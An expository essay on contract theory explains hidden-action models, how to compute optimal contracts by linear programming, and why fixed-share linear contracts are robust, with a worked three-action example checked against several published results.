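# Linear contracts for hidden effort: when to use them and how to compute the best share

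## The hidden-action problem and the contracts a principal can offer

In a linear contract, one party pays another a fixed share of whatever the other's work brings in. A salesperson on a ten percent commission and a novelist on royalties both work under linear contracts. These contracts are a topic in contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how to set payment terms when the person doing the work and the person profiting from it want different things. Economists call the person who designs the payment and receives the reward the principal, and the person who does the work the agent. By custom, the principal is "she" and the agent is "he".

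*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) gives the example of a salesperson who promotes a company's range of products, some of which earn the company more than others. Promoting them takes effort, which the company may be unable to observe, but it can count the orders. If harder work tends to bring in more orders, the company has a reason to tie pay to orders instead of offering a flat salary that the salesperson would collect regardless of effort. Orders are an imperfect measure of effort because they also depend on luck.

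In the hidden-action problem, which economists also call moral hazard, the principal sees the outcome but not the action that led to it. An employer, for example, may see how much a salesperson sold but not what he did to sell it. In *Algorithmic Contract Theory*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024) distinguish this from hidden-type problems, in which the missing information is about the people themselves, such as an auction in which the seller does not know how much each bidder values the item.

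Paying by results changes what people do. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the 2016 Nobel prize in economics, *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström*, cites Edward Lazear's study of a car-glass company that switched from fixed pay to piece rates. Output per worker rose by 44 percent. About half of the rise came from the average worker responding to the new incentive, and the rest from more productive people choosing to work there. The principal still has to decide how much to pay for each result.

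### The model

The agent chooses one of n actions. Action i has a cost to him of c_i, which is zero or more and may represent money spent or the unpleasantness of the effort. The action leads at random to one of m outcomes. Under action i, outcome j has probability q_ij and gives the principal a reward r_j of zero or more. The expected reward of action i, written R_i, is the sum over outcomes of q_ij times r_j. In the basic model, the principal knows all these numbers but cannot see which action the agent took.

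A contract is therefore a list of payments t_1, …, t_m, one for each outcome. The principal offers the list, the agent picks an action, chance picks the outcome, and the principal collects the reward and pays what she promised for it. Under action i she pays T_i on average, the sum of q_ij times t_j. Both parties are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about averages, so their expected utilities are

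- U_A = T_i − c_i for the agent,
- U_P = R_i − T_i for the principal.

The principal's and the agent's expected payoffs add up to W_i = R_i − c_i, the welfare of action i. A change in the payments can affect the principal by changing how the two divide this welfare and by leading the agent to choose an action with a different welfare.

Under limited liability, payments cannot be negative, so money flows only from the principal to the agent. The agent is also free to turn the contract down. *Contract Theory* (Carroll, 2021) writes this as a separate condition, under which the agent must expect at least as much as he would get by walking away. The algorithmic literature usually assumes instead that one of the actions costs nothing. Because payments are never negative, an agent who chooses that action gets at least zero, so he has no reason to refuse the contract.

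Given a contract, the agent chooses a best response, an action that maximises T_i − c_i. Ties matter because the cheapest contract for a given action often leaves the agent indifferent between that action and another, while the principal usually prefers one of the two. By convention, the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, give the usual justification that a small change in the payments would make him strictly prefer the action she wants. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) instead models an agent who picks, among all nearly best actions, the one that is worst for the principal.

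### Why the agent does not simply buy the project

Without limited liability, the problem is easy to solve. Let W* be the highest welfare that any action can produce. The principal sells the project to the agent for W*, which amounts to a contract with payments t_j = r_j − W*. If the agent takes action i, his expected utility is R_i − W* − c_i, or W_i − W*. His best choice is the action with the highest welfare, which gives him an expected utility of zero, and the principal receives W* whatever the outcome. Carroll gives a short proof that she cannot do better. The two expected utilities always add up to the welfare of the chosen action, which is at most W*, and an agent who can get zero by declining the contract will not accept less.

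The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls this arrangement a franchise contract, in which the agent pays a fixed fee and keeps everything he earns. Because he bears all the costs and receives all the benefits of his choice, hidden action does no harm and nobody needs to watch him.

But the agent must pay the fee even when the project goes badly. He may not have the money, or the law may forbid such a contract. He may also dislike risk, in which case he would want a discount for bearing all of it. Dütting and colleagues note in their 2018 paper that salespeople do not typically buy the company. Economists have traditionally ruled out the sale by assuming that the agent is risk-averse. Limited liability also rules it out, and Carroll prefers it for his exposition because both parties can still be risk-neutral. This also keeps the problem of finding the best contract linear.

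### An example, and how to find its best contract

The following instance comes from the 2026 introduction by Dütting and colleagues. It has three actions and three possible rewards.

| | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 7 | Cost c_i | Expected reward R_i | Welfare W_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

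Action 1 amounts to doing nothing. Action 3 takes the most effort and has the highest welfare, 4. If the principal could sell the project, she would charge 4 for it, and the agent would take action 3 and break even on average. Limited liability rules out this sale because one time in six the agent would receive a reward of only 1 and lose 3, in addition to his effort cost of 2.

Suppose she instead pays 0 for a reward of 0, 1 for a reward of 1, and 3 for a reward of 7. If the agent takes action 2, he is paid 2 on average and keeps 1 after costs. If he takes action 3, he is paid 8/3 on average and keeps 2/3. He therefore takes action 2, and the principal gets 4 − 2 = 2 on average.

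To find the best contract systematically, fix an action first and look for the cheapest way to induce it. With the action fixed, the expected reward R_i is fixed too, and only the expected payment remains to be minimised. For action i the task is to

- minimise the sum over j of q_ij t_j,
- subject to T_i − c_i ≥ T_k − c_k for every other action k,
- and t_j ≥ 0 for every outcome j.

The objective and all the constraints are linear in the payments, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The principal solves one program per action, subtracts the cheapest payment for that action from R_i, and chooses the action with the largest difference. Optimising over payments and actions together is not a linear problem, because the agent's choice jumps from one action to another as the payments change.

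The method goes back to Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*. They showed that if the agent's utility separates into a part for the action and a part for the pay, the principal can find the best way to induce a given action by solving a convex program. The program is linear when the agent is risk-neutral.

The running example is small enough to solve by hand.

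Action 1 needs no payment at all, and earns the principal 0.

To induce action 2, the principal must pay at least 1 on average, because the agent has to recover his cost of 1. The payments (0, 0, 2) meet this minimum exactly. The agent then gets 1 − 1 = 0 from action 2, no less than from action 1, and 5/3 − 2 = −1/3 from action 3, so he is willing to choose action 2. The principal earns 4 − 1 = 3.

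Action 3 is harder, because the agent has to prefer it to action 2. That requires

t_2/6 + 5t_3/6 − 2 ≥ t_2/2 + t_3/2 − 1,

which simplifies to t_3 ≥ t_2 + 3. The expected payment t_2/6 + 5t_3/6 is then at least t_2 + 5/2, and it is smallest when t_2 = 0 and t_3 = 3. The contract (0, 0, 3) costs 2.5 on average and gives the agent 0.5 from action 3, which beats the zero he would get from action 1. The principal earns 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. This is the best of the three results, so (0, 0, 3) is the optimal contract.

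Under this contract, the agent is indifferent between actions 2 and 3, which each give him 0.5, so he chooses action 3 by the tie-breaking rule. A principal who does not want to rely on that rule can pay 3.01 for the top reward, which makes action 3 strictly better for the agent and costs her less than 0.01 on average. Limited liability costs the principal 0.5, the difference between the full welfare of 4 and her payoff of 3.5, and this amount goes to the agent.

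The contract (0, 1, 3) differs from the optimal one only by an extra payment for the reward of 1. This payment makes the contract worse because a reward of 1 is three times as likely under action 2 as under action 3, so it encourages the agent to exert less effort. A reward of 7 is 5/3 times as likely under action 3 as under action 2. The probability of an outcome under action 3 divided by its probability under action 2 is called a likelihood ratio, and in this example the best contract pays only for the outcome with the highest ratio.

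Some actions cannot be induced by any contract. A fourth action in the example would be one of these if it had probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 for the three rewards and a cost of 0.8. An agent who tossed a coin between actions 1 and 2 would produce the same probabilities at an average cost of 0.5. Whatever the payments, the agent would therefore prefer at least one of those two actions to the fourth, so the linear program for the fourth action has no solution. Dütting and colleagues credit Hermalin and Katz with the general result that a contract can induce an action, up to ties, unless some mixture of the other actions yields the same outcome probabilities at a lower average cost.

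### Why optimal contracts trouble people

Optimal contracts are often much stranger than (0, 0, 3), which looks like a reasonable bonus for a big success. The 2018 paper by Dütting and colleagues opens with an instance that has four actions and six rewards. The last row shows the optimal payments, rounded.

| | 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
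| Action 2 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 2 |
| Action 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 2.2 |
| Payment | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 3.93 | 2.04 | 0 | |

The principal wants action 3, which has an expected reward of 4.99. She pays 2.04 for it on average and keeps 2.95. All four actions give the agent the same utility, about 0.04, so he takes action 3 only because he breaks ties in her favour.

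The pay rises to 3.93 at a reward of 5, then falls to 2.04 at 5.1 and to zero at 5.2. A salesperson on this contract with orders worth 5.2 would gain by cancelling orders worth 0.2, which would raise his pay from zero to 3.93. The company would lose the cancelled orders and pay him 3.93 more.

The contract pays this way because the principal wants the agent to choose action 3 rather than action 4, which costs him more and yields slightly less welfare. A reward of 5.2 occurs only under action 4, so paying for it would only encourage that action. A reward of 5.1 is also more likely under action 4 than under action 3, but it never occurs under actions 1 and 2, so a moderate payment for it helps deter those. A reward of 5 is equally likely under actions 3 and 4, so she can pay generously for it without favouring action 4.

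Dütting and Talgam-Cohen (2019), in their tutorial slides *Contract Theory*, attribute the oddity to the two roles that rewards play in the model. A reward is both money to share and evidence about what the agent did. The optimal contract bases payments on the evidence, even where this makes no sense as a way of sharing money.

Pay in this example does not always rise with the reward, even though the example satisfies the monotone likelihood ratio property, as Dütting and Talgam-Cohen note. This property requires that higher rewards be stronger evidence of costlier actions. It guarantees rising pay when there are only two actions, but with more actions, the guarantee needs further assumptions that are harder to defend. If the principal insists that a better result never earn less, or that at most two outcomes carry pay, she can no longer induce action 3 for an average payment of 2.04.

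A second complaint is that the principal has to know too much. The linear programs take every outcome probability of every action as input, 24 of them in the six-reward instance, and small differences among them can change the answer. In the running example, if the true probability of a reward of 7 under action 3 is 0.82 instead of 5/6, with the rest going to a reward of 1, then the contract (0, 0, 3) leaves the agent 0.46 from action 3, less than the 0.5 he gets from action 2. He switches to action 2, and the principal earns 2.5 instead of the 3.5 she expected. A payment of 3.125 for the top reward would have kept him on action 3, but she would have needed the correct probability to calculate it.

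Carroll considers specialised algorithms for optimal incentive schemes to be of limited interest, because in practice nobody can describe the situation in enough detail to use them. That seems too harsh on algorithms in general, since some need much less input than others, but it is a reasonable objection to the full linear program. The size of the input can also be a problem. Dütting and Talgam-Cohen use the example of a website owner who hires a marketing agent to attract several kinds of visitor. If every combination of kinds counts as a separate outcome, each new kind doubles the number of outcomes, m, so a method whose running time grows modestly with m may still take too long.

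### The linear contract

A linear contract replaces the m separate payments with one number, a share α between 0 and 1. The principal chooses α and pays t_j = α r_j for each outcome j. If the agent takes action i, the agent's expected payoff is αR_i − c_i and the principal's is (1 − α)R_i. The payments are never negative, because the rewards are not, and they never fall as the reward rises, so the salesperson gains nothing by cancelling orders. The probabilities matter only through the averages R_i, so the principal needs much less information. The arguments for the robustness of linear contracts also start from this property.

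Commissions and royalties are familiar examples. In their 2026 introduction, Dütting and colleagues add a newer one, an AI agent that produces marketing content for a brand. They write that providers now usually charge by the token (a small unit of text) or by subscription, but the brand could instead tie payment to profit or audience engagement.

The principal earns less in exchange for this simplicity. In the running example, the best share earns her 3, against 3.5 from (0, 0, 3). The loss is larger in the six-reward instance. The agent stays at action 1 until she offers him about 67 percent, and at that share she would keep only 1.63 of the 4.99 that action 3 brings in. Her best share is therefore zero. She pays nothing, the agent takes his free action, and she collects 2.01 instead of 2.95.

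## Reasons to choose a fixed share

Fixed shares are used in many trades besides sales and publishing. A sharecropper keeps part of the harvest and gives the rest to the landowner, and a franchisee pays the franchisor a percentage of sales. Dütting and colleagues call linear contracts the most widespread kind in practice. The only other common form they know of is the debt contract, which pays the agent nothing for the lowest outcomes and otherwise resembles a linear contract. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, points to the references collected by Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine (1995) and by Chu and Sappington (2007) for evidence of how often simple incentive schemes occur.

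The popularity of linear contracts is weak evidence that they are good, since people may use them out of habit or because they are easy to explain. A stronger case would show that a principal who could offer any contract would still choose a linear one. In the basic model she often would not, as the running example showed. Each argument below therefore changes the basic model, and it applies to a principal only to the extent that her situation matches that change.

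### Effort repeated day after day

*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1987) gave an early explanation. In its model, an agent who dislikes risk works over a period of time, watches the results come in, and can change his effort along the way.

In a simplified version of the argument, the agent is a salesperson who visits one customer a day for 100 days. Each visit ends in a sale or no sale, and more effort that day makes a sale more likely. The principal sees the whole record, so she could pay extra for streaks, a strong finish or passing a quota. Suppose the agent's utility is −e^(−ρz), where z is his total pay minus his total cost of effort and ρ measures his risk aversion. He then judges the next gamble in the same way however much he has already earned, because earlier earnings only multiply all his utilities by the same constant.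 His past sales therefore don't affect how he responds to a bonus or how much extra he wants for bearing the risk. If a bonus of b per sale is best on the first day, it is best on every later day, whatever has happened before. His total pay is then a fixed amount plus b for each sale, which is linear in the number of sales.

Holmström and Milgrom worked in continuous time, where output follows a random path (a Brownian motion) and the agent controls its average direction. The principal may base pay on the entire path, but the best contract is a linear function of the end point alone. In the 1985 working-paper version, they add that one can compute this contract by solving a one-period problem in which the principal must choose a linear rule.

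In that one-period problem, the agent chooses effort a at a cost of ka²/2. Output is a plus normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance σ². The principal pays a salary s plus a share α of output. An agent with exponential utility values a normally distributed payment at its mean minus ρ/2 times its variance, so the contract is worth

s + αa − ka²/2 − ρα²σ²/2

to him. This is highest at a = α/k. If he could get zero elsewhere, a risk-neutral principal sets the salary so that the expression equals zero. She then keeps the expected output minus the cost of effort and the cost of risk, which is

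α/k − α²/(2k) − ρα²σ²/2.

The derivative with respect to α is 1/k − α/k − ρασ². Setting it to zero gives

α = 1/(1 + ρkσ²).

The best share is lower when the agent is more averse to risk, when the cost of extra effort rises faster, or when output depends more on luck. The numerical example measures money in thousands of dollars and uses k = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1.

| Standard deviation of noise, σ | Share α | Effort a | Salary s | Principal's expected profit |
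|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 8 | −2.4 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.6 | 1 |

Strictly speaking, these contracts are affine, because they combine a share with a fixed payment. They also ignore limited liability. In the first row, the agent pays 2,400 dollars to take the job. In the other rows he may still owe money at the end, because normally distributed noise sometimes makes output negative. If the agent does not mind risk, ρ is zero and the share is 1, so the principal sells him the project, as in the previous section. Only the agent's dislike of risk keeps the share below 1 in this model, whereas limited liability does so in the basic model.

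The shortcut depends on the repeated setting. The slides for Holmström's Nobel lecture, on the Nobel Prize (2018) website, include an example by James Mirrlees in which the principal punishes very rare failures severely and earns almost as much as if she could observe effort. When noise is normally distributed, an idle agent is far more likely to produce a disastrous result than a hard-working one. A flat wage with a ruinous penalty for disasters can therefore motivate the agent while hardly ever exposing him to the penalty. This contract beats any linear one if the agent chooses his effort once. But if he can watch his results as he works, he can slack off while he is clear of the penalty and work only when he gets close to it.

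Holmström and Milgrom attributed their result partly to the agent's freedom to exploit complicated contracts. Carroll argues instead that it holds because the problem looks the same at every moment, which depends on exponential utility. *Aggregation and Convexity in the Provision of Dynamic Incentives* (Hemmer, 2017) shows that the form of the agent's preferences does matter. It changes them while keeping most of the model, and finds that the best contract gains a curved part on top of the linear one. Edmans and Gabaix obtain similarly tractable contracts without exponential utility, normal noise or continuous time, by letting the agent act after he has seen each period's noise. Carroll notes, though, that their analysis is mostly about how to induce a particular action, and less about which action is most profitable for the principal.

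### Agents who can shift risk or timing

A salesperson who gets a bonus for passing an annual quota has reason to bring orders forward if he is just short of it in December, and to delay them until January if he has already passed it. *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2020) cites studies by Oyer and by Larkin that document salespeople doing this. An agent can also game a contract by taking risks.

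In the running example, the optimal contract (0, 0, 3) pays nothing for a reward of 1 and 3 for a reward of 7. Suppose an agent about to deliver a reward of 1 can exchange it for a gamble that produces 7 with probability 1/7 and 0 otherwise. The gamble leaves the expected reward at 1 but raises his expected pay from 0 to 3/7. With the gamble available, action 2 is worth 12/7 − 1, or about 0.71, to him, and action 3 is worth 18/7 − 2, or about 0.57. He therefore takes action 2, and the principal earns 2.29 instead of 3.5.

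The principal can make the agent choose action 3 again by raising the top payment to 3.5. The gamble then turns a reward of 1 into an expected payment of 0.5, so the agent receives half of the expected reward whichever action he takes. The principal now earns only 3, the same as from a linear contract with a share of one half.

*Managerial Incentives* (Diamond 1995, an early version of an article published in 1998) studies an agent who chooses a project as well as whether to make an effort. Suppose there are three rewards, 0, r_2 and r_3, with payments 0, t_2 and t_3. If the agent makes the effort, he can choose among projects. A project that gives r_2 with probability g gives r_3 with probability h(g), and h falls as g rises. The agent maximises his expected pay, t_2 g + t_3 h(g), so his choice of project depends only on the ratio t_2/t_3. The principal's expected reward before pay is r_2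 g + r_3 h(g). The agent picks the project that maximises it only if t_2/t_3 equals r_2/r_3, which means his pay is a fixed share of the reward.

A nonlinear contract may be worthwhile if it induces effort more cheaply, but Diamond shows that the best contract approaches a linear one as the cost of effort shrinks relative to the rewards. He has in mind a firm with profits in the billions whose managers will make the effort for a few million. The result holds only if the agent can adjust the probabilities in as many independent ways as the principal can adjust the payments. If the agent has fewer ways to respond, many contracts lead to the same choice of project, and the principal can pick the one that induces effort most cheaply.

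Another of Diamond's results holds even when effort is costly. Suppose that, with or without effort, the agent can gamble or insure himself to rearrange the probabilities of the rewards in any way that keeps the expected reward the same. Then a linear contract induces effort at least as cheaply as any other. For example, suppose the rewards are 0, 3 and 10, and an effort costing 1 raises the expected reward from 2 to 6.

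- A share of 1/4 gives the agent 0.5 without effort and 1.5 with it, which just covers his cost. The principal pays 1.5 on average.
- A bonus for any reward of at least 3 is easier to game. Without effort, the agent can arrange to reach 3 two times in three. With effort he can make sure of it. The bonus must be 3 to make up for his cost, so the principal pays 3 on average.
- A bonus only for a reward of 10 must be 2.5. The agent reaches it with probability 0.6 if he makes the effort, so the principal again pays 1.5.

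Diamond's result shows that no contract is better than a linear one. But the third contract does equally well, so the result doesn't give the principal a reason to prefer the linear contract to every other.

Barron and colleagues remove some of these ties. Their agent chooses how hard to work, sees a preliminary result, and can then add any noise that leaves the average unchanged. He gambles wherever pay is convex, meaning that it rises faster at higher results, so the principal loses nothing by offering a contract that never curves upwards. If he could not gamble, she would concentrate pay on the best results, because that is the cheapest way to motivate a risk-neutral agent with limited liability. Because he can, the closest she can come is a straight line. If she is even slightly risk-averse, the straight line is strictly better for her than any other contract. Barron and colleagues also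 show that the problem has the same mathematical form when the agent moves sales between dates, so the result covers the December quota too.

The best contract can be curved if either of two assumptions changes. If the agent is risk-averse, the principal has to ensure that the agent's utility, rather than his pay, never curves upwards as results improve, and the best contract may flatten out at high results. If adding noise to the results is costly to the agent, the best contract curves upwards by just less than would make gambling worthwhile, and it approaches a straight line as that cost falls to zero. On this argument, a principal whose agent has little room to gamble has little reason to give up a well-designed bonus.

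Gaming can also justify ignoring rivals' results when setting an agent's pay. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), sets out his informativeness principle, under which the principal should use any signal that carries additional information about what the agent did. If rival firms also had a bad year, for instance, bad luck probably explains some of the agent's poor results, but a simple share ignores this evidence. Diamond argues that if pay depends on the comparison with rivals, an agent who can change how closely his results follow the industry's will do so, which lowers the principal's expected reward. She does better to ignore the rivals when the cost of effort is small relative to rewards. Holmström makes a similar exception for oil executives, because removing the effect of oil prices from their pay would distort their investment decisions.

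The case for a linear contract applies when the agent receives a share of what the principal actually gains. A payment proportional to some other measure can reward the wrong behavior. Holmström mentions the bank Wells Fargo, where strong sales incentives led some managers to sell phony accounts. A payment proportional to the number of accounts would also have rewarded phony accounts, even though they earn a bank nothing.

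### Actions the principal does not know about

Carroll's 2015 article considers a different problem, in which the principal knows some of the agent's possible actions but suspects that he has others, and has no idea how likely any of them are. She judges each contract by its guarantee, the lowest expected profit it could give her whatever other actions he has. Both parties are risk-neutral, and limited liability applies.

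It may seem that she can guarantee nothing, but a linear contract gives her a simple argument. Take a known action with expected reward R and cost c. Under a share α, the agent can get αR − c from it, so he will accept nothing worse. If he chooses some unknown action with expected reward R′ and cost c′, then

αR′ ≥ αR′ − c′ ≥ αR − c.

The principal keeps (1 − α)R′, which is (1 − α)/α times the agent's expected pay αR′. Her expected profit is therefore at least

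((1 − α)/α) × (αR − c) = (1 − α)(R − c/α).

This bound is exact, because the agent might have an action that costs nothing and gives him only a hair more than αR − c. To find the best share, multiply out to get R + c − αR − c/α. The derivative is c/α² − R, which is zero at

α = √(c/R),

and the guarantee at that share is R + c − 2√(cR), or (√R − √c)². The principal works this out for every known action and uses the one with the largest √R − √c.

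In the running example, √4 − √1 = 1 for action 2 and √6 − √2 ≈ 1.035 for action 3. Action 3 is therefore the best choice, with a share of √(2/6) ≈ 0.577 and a guarantee of about 1.07. In the worst case, the agent takes a free action with an expected reward of about 2.54, and the principal keeps 42 percent of it. The table compares several contracts for the same example.

| Contract | Profit if the three known actions are the only ones | Guarantee if there may be others |
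|---|---|---|
| Payments (0, 0, 3) | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| Share 1/4 | 3 | 0 |
| Share 3/7 | 2.29 | 0.95 |
| Share 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| Share 0.577 | 2.54 | 1.07 |

A share of 1/4 guarantees nothing because it leaves the agent with zero from the known actions. He would then switch to any free action that pays him a little, even if it produces almost nothing.

Carroll's main theorem states that no other contract has a better guarantee than the best linear one, as long as the principal does not choose the contract at random. The proof turns an arbitrary contract into a linear one that is at least as good. For example, under the contract (0, 0, 3), plotting each reward against its payment gives the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (7, 3). Every action, known or unknown, has an expected reward and payment in the triangle with these corners. The agent can get 0.5 from a known action, so he will choose only actions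 whose expected payment is at least 0.5. The worst of these for the principal is on the triangle's upper edge. It yields a reward of 7 with probability 1/6 and 0 otherwise, so she receives 7/6 on average, pays 1/2 and keeps 2/3.

Extending that upper edge gives a new contract, the line from (0, 0) to (7, 3), which is linear with a share of 3/7. It pays at least as much as the old contract at every reward, so the agent can now count on 0.71 from the known actions instead of 0.5. The principal's profit along this line is always 4/3 of the agent's pay, so a higher floor on his pay also raises the floor on her profit, from 0.67 to 0.95. The same construction works for any contract worth considering. The line may cross the vertical axis above zero, which makes the contract affine. The principal then drops the constant payment, which costs her money without affecting what the agent does.

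The guarantee depends on assumptions that a principal can check. It fails if the agent might be able to steal the output, because an unknown action could then give him a large private benefit instead of a cost. Without limited liability, the principal would again sell the project. The result holds even if she considers only one action beyond those she knows, as long as that action can take any form. If she knew that hidden actions could only be slight variations on the known ones, the proof would fail.

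The most obvious objection is that in the worst case the agent can produce large rewards at no cost. Carroll answers by assuming that the principal knows a minimum cost for each level of expected reward. A linear contract is still optimal if this minimum cost is convex in expected reward, meaning that its slope never falls as expected reward rises. It may not be optimal if the principal also knows that steady results cost the agent more than erratic ones with the same average. In one such example from Carroll, the best contract is quadratic in the reward.

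*A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models* (Walton and Carroll, 2022) extends the argument from one person to an organisation, using two conditions that together make linear contracts optimal. Richness means that if the organisation might respond to a contract with some distribution of output, it might also respond with any other distribution that has the same average and earns it more. Responsiveness means that if a new contract pays more for everything the organisation might have done under the old one, and less for something it would not have done, the organisation still will not do that thing.

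They apply this to a principal who hires a supervisor, who in turn hires an agent. Linear contracts are optimal for the principal if the supervisor knows exactly what the agent can do, or if the supervisor may know more than the principal but still fears unknown actions and plans for the worst. If the supervisor knows no more than the principal, linear contracts may not be optimal, because Responsiveness fails even though Richness still holds. A firm that hires a contractor with its own subcontractors therefore cannot assume that the single-agent result applies.

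### Known averages, unknown distributions

Dütting and colleagues reached a similar conclusion under a different assumption about what the principal doesn't know. She knows every action, its cost c_i and its expected reward R_i, but not the distribution of its rewards. They proved that, among all contracts with limited liability, the best linear contract has the highest worst-case expected profit over all distributions with those expected rewards.

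Half of the argument is immediate, because the distributions affect a linear contract only through the averages R_i. The same is true of an affine contract, which adds a constant. Any such contract therefore performs equally well under all distributions with the same averages.

The other half uses distributions with only two possible outcomes. Suppose that the lowest reward is 0 and the highest is r_m, and take any contract, with payments t_1 for the lowest reward and t_m for the highest. Let each action i produce r_m with probability R_i/r_m and 0 otherwise. The average is R_i, as it should be. The expected payment for action i is then

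t_1 + (t_m − t_1) × R_i/r_m,

which is the height at R_i of the straight line from (0, t_1) to (r_m, t_m). The payments for rewards in between never come into play. Under these distributions, the agent faces the same expected payments as under the affine contract that follows this line, so he takes the same action and the principal earns the same profit. The original contract's worst case can be no better than this. The affine contract earns this profit under every distribution, and dropping its constant payment t_1 gives a linear contract that earns at least as much.

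If t_m is lower than t_1, the line slopes downwards, so it can't be used as a linear contract, which needs a share of at least zero. Paying nothing does at least as well. With zero pay, the agent picks the zero-cost action with the highest expected reward, by the tie-breaking rule. A downward slope could only lead him to an action with the same or a lower expected reward.

Dütting and colleagues give a longer proof. They add a second set of two-point distributions, which use a reward at which the contract departs from the straight line. They also treat contracts above and below the line separately. Zuo (2026) points out in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* that the distributions on 0 and r_m alone are enough.

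In the running example, these distributions put all the probability on rewards of 0 and 7. Action 2 then yields 7 with probability 4/7, and action 3 with probability 6/7. Under the payments (0, 0, 3), the agent chooses action 2 and the principal earns 2.29. This is the same result as when the agent could gamble, because staking every reward of 1 on a fair gamble produces these same distributions. The principal earns 3 from the best linear contract in every case. She would earn 3.5 from (0, 0, 3) if the original probabilities were right, so by choosing the linear contract she gives up 0.5 to protect herself against being wrong about them.

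Whether she should accept that loss depends on how she got the averages. A firm may have a fair idea of what a sales campaign brings in on average without knowing how often it fails completely. But if it calculated the average from a long record of past campaigns, the record also shows the spread, and the firm has little reason to ignore it. The theorem suits a principal whose averages come from rough judgement or summary figures. However, it assumes that she knows the averages exactly, which even she may doubt.

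Zuo extends the result to an agent who divides his effort among several tasks. The principal sees one signal per task, such as sales and customer ratings, and knows the average signals that each choice of effort produces. The two-point proof fails with several signals because no single pair of extreme outcomes can represent the rest. For each choice of effort, Zuo calculates the most that the agent could earn on average under any distribution with those averages, then finds the effort at which this maximum exceeds the cost of effort by the largest amount.

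At that effort, a flat surface (a straight line if there is only one task) touches the graph of the maximum pay from above. This surface defines an affine contract that leads the agent to choose the same effort. Under some distribution concentrated on outcomes where the two contracts pay the same amount, the original contract also leads to that effort, at the same expected pay. The original contract is therefore no better in its worst case than the affine one. The argument requires the cost of effort to be strictly convex, meaning that each further bit of effort costs more than the one before.

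Zuo shows that when several principals share one agent, some set of affine contracts improves, or at least does not lower, every principal's worst case. He also studies teams whose agents do not know the distributions and insist on choices that hold up under all of them. In such a team, if even one agent's contract is not affine, the only equilibrium is zero effort by everyone. This result depends on the agents being very cautious, so we can infer little from it about a team whose members are willing to act on a reasonable guess.

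### Drawing the share at random

Carroll's theorem covers only contracts that the principal chooses without randomizing. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, showed that whenever the best linear contract has a share above zero, she can get a strictly higher guarantee by choosing at random between two linear contracts and telling the agent which one applies before he acts.

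The running example shows why. At a share of 0.577, the worst case for the principal is that the agent also has a free action with an expected reward of about 2.54. At a share of 0.477, it is a free action with an expected reward of about 1.90. But no single set of actions is worst for both shares. If the agent has both free actions, he takes the more productive one at either share, because both are free. If he has only the less productive one, he ignores it at the higher share and takes action 3. If the principal chooses between the two shares with equal probability, the worst-case expected reward stays at 2.54, but half of the time she pays the agent a smaller part of it. Her guarantee rises from 1.07 to about 1.20.

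Even if the best plan is a lottery over contracts, each contract in it can be a fixed share, so the principal doesn't need the strange optimal contracts that linear ones were supposed to replace. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in any lottery over finitely many contracts, the principal can replace each contract with a linear one, keep the probabilities the same, and have at least as good a guarantee.

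They also found the best lottery. Let U(α) be the most that the agent can get from the known actions under a share α. The highest possible guarantee is the maximum over α of

U(α) / (−ln(1 − α)).

If a share α* above zero attains the maximum, the principal draws her share at random from between 0 and α*. The probability that it is at most α is ln(1 − α)/ln(1 − α*), so higher shares are somewhat more likely than lower ones. In the running example, α* is about 0.70 and the average share is about 0.41. The guarantee is about 1.83, compared with 1.07 from the best single share.

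If the principal knows only one action, and it costs half of what it brings in, a lottery over contracts more than doubles her guarantee. The ratio grows without limit as the cost approaches the reward. The agent can gain too. In one example by Kambhampati and colleagues, the principal knows a free action with an expected reward of 1.25 and another with an expected reward of 4 and a cost of 1. Her best single contract pays essentially nothing and guarantees her 1.25. The best lottery guarantees her 1.53 and leaves the agent better off, because he almost always gets a positive share.

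The lottery helps only if the agent's possible actions are already settled when the principal draws the share. If she assumes the worst case arises after the draw, each share has its own worst case and she gains nothing from the lottery. Kambhampati notes that a cautious decision-maker may reasonably make that assumption. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a lottery held just before the agent sees the contract can hardly change which agent she hired or what he can do. That seems right when the uncertainty is about such facts, and it means that Carroll's single share is not her most cautious choice.

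### How much weight to give the worst case

In their robustness results, Carroll, Dütting and colleagues, and Zuo all judge a contract by the worst that could happen. Holmström and Milgrom had already suspected that linear contracts are popular because they are robust, and that a model in which the principal assigns probabilities to everything could not show this well. Carroll intended his model to fill that gap. He suggests, loosely, that people who write contracts cannot describe their situation in full, so they settle for a contract that does reasonably well across many possible situations. He does not claim that they actually maximise a guaranteed payoff.

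The running example supports this looser reading over the literal one. Raising the share from 1/2 to 0.577 increases the guarantee by only 0.07, but lowers the profit by 0.46 if the principal's list of actions is complete. She would have to be extremely pessimistic to prefer the larger share. Raising the share from 1/4 to 1/2 increases the guarantee from 0 to 1 and does not lower her profit if the list is complete. The formula behind both results is more useful for checking contracts she is already considering than for choosing one.

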